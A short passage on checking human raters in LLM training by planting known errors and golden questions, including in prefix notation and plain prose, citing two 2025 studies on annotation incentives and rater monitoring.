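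Such payments require answers that the developer already knows to be right or wrong, and planting errors is one way to get them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that hidden test questions for raters should have near-certain answers and look like ordinary questions. Errors planted only in plain prose would therefore reveal little about how well raters check prefix notation. A developer should plant both errors and correct answers in each format, so that raters don't learn to treat the notation itself as a sign of a planted error.

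Checking whether raters agree with themselves won't catch a hidden error that they miss every time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this kind of monitoring because comparing raters with experts works poorly when people have different preferences.
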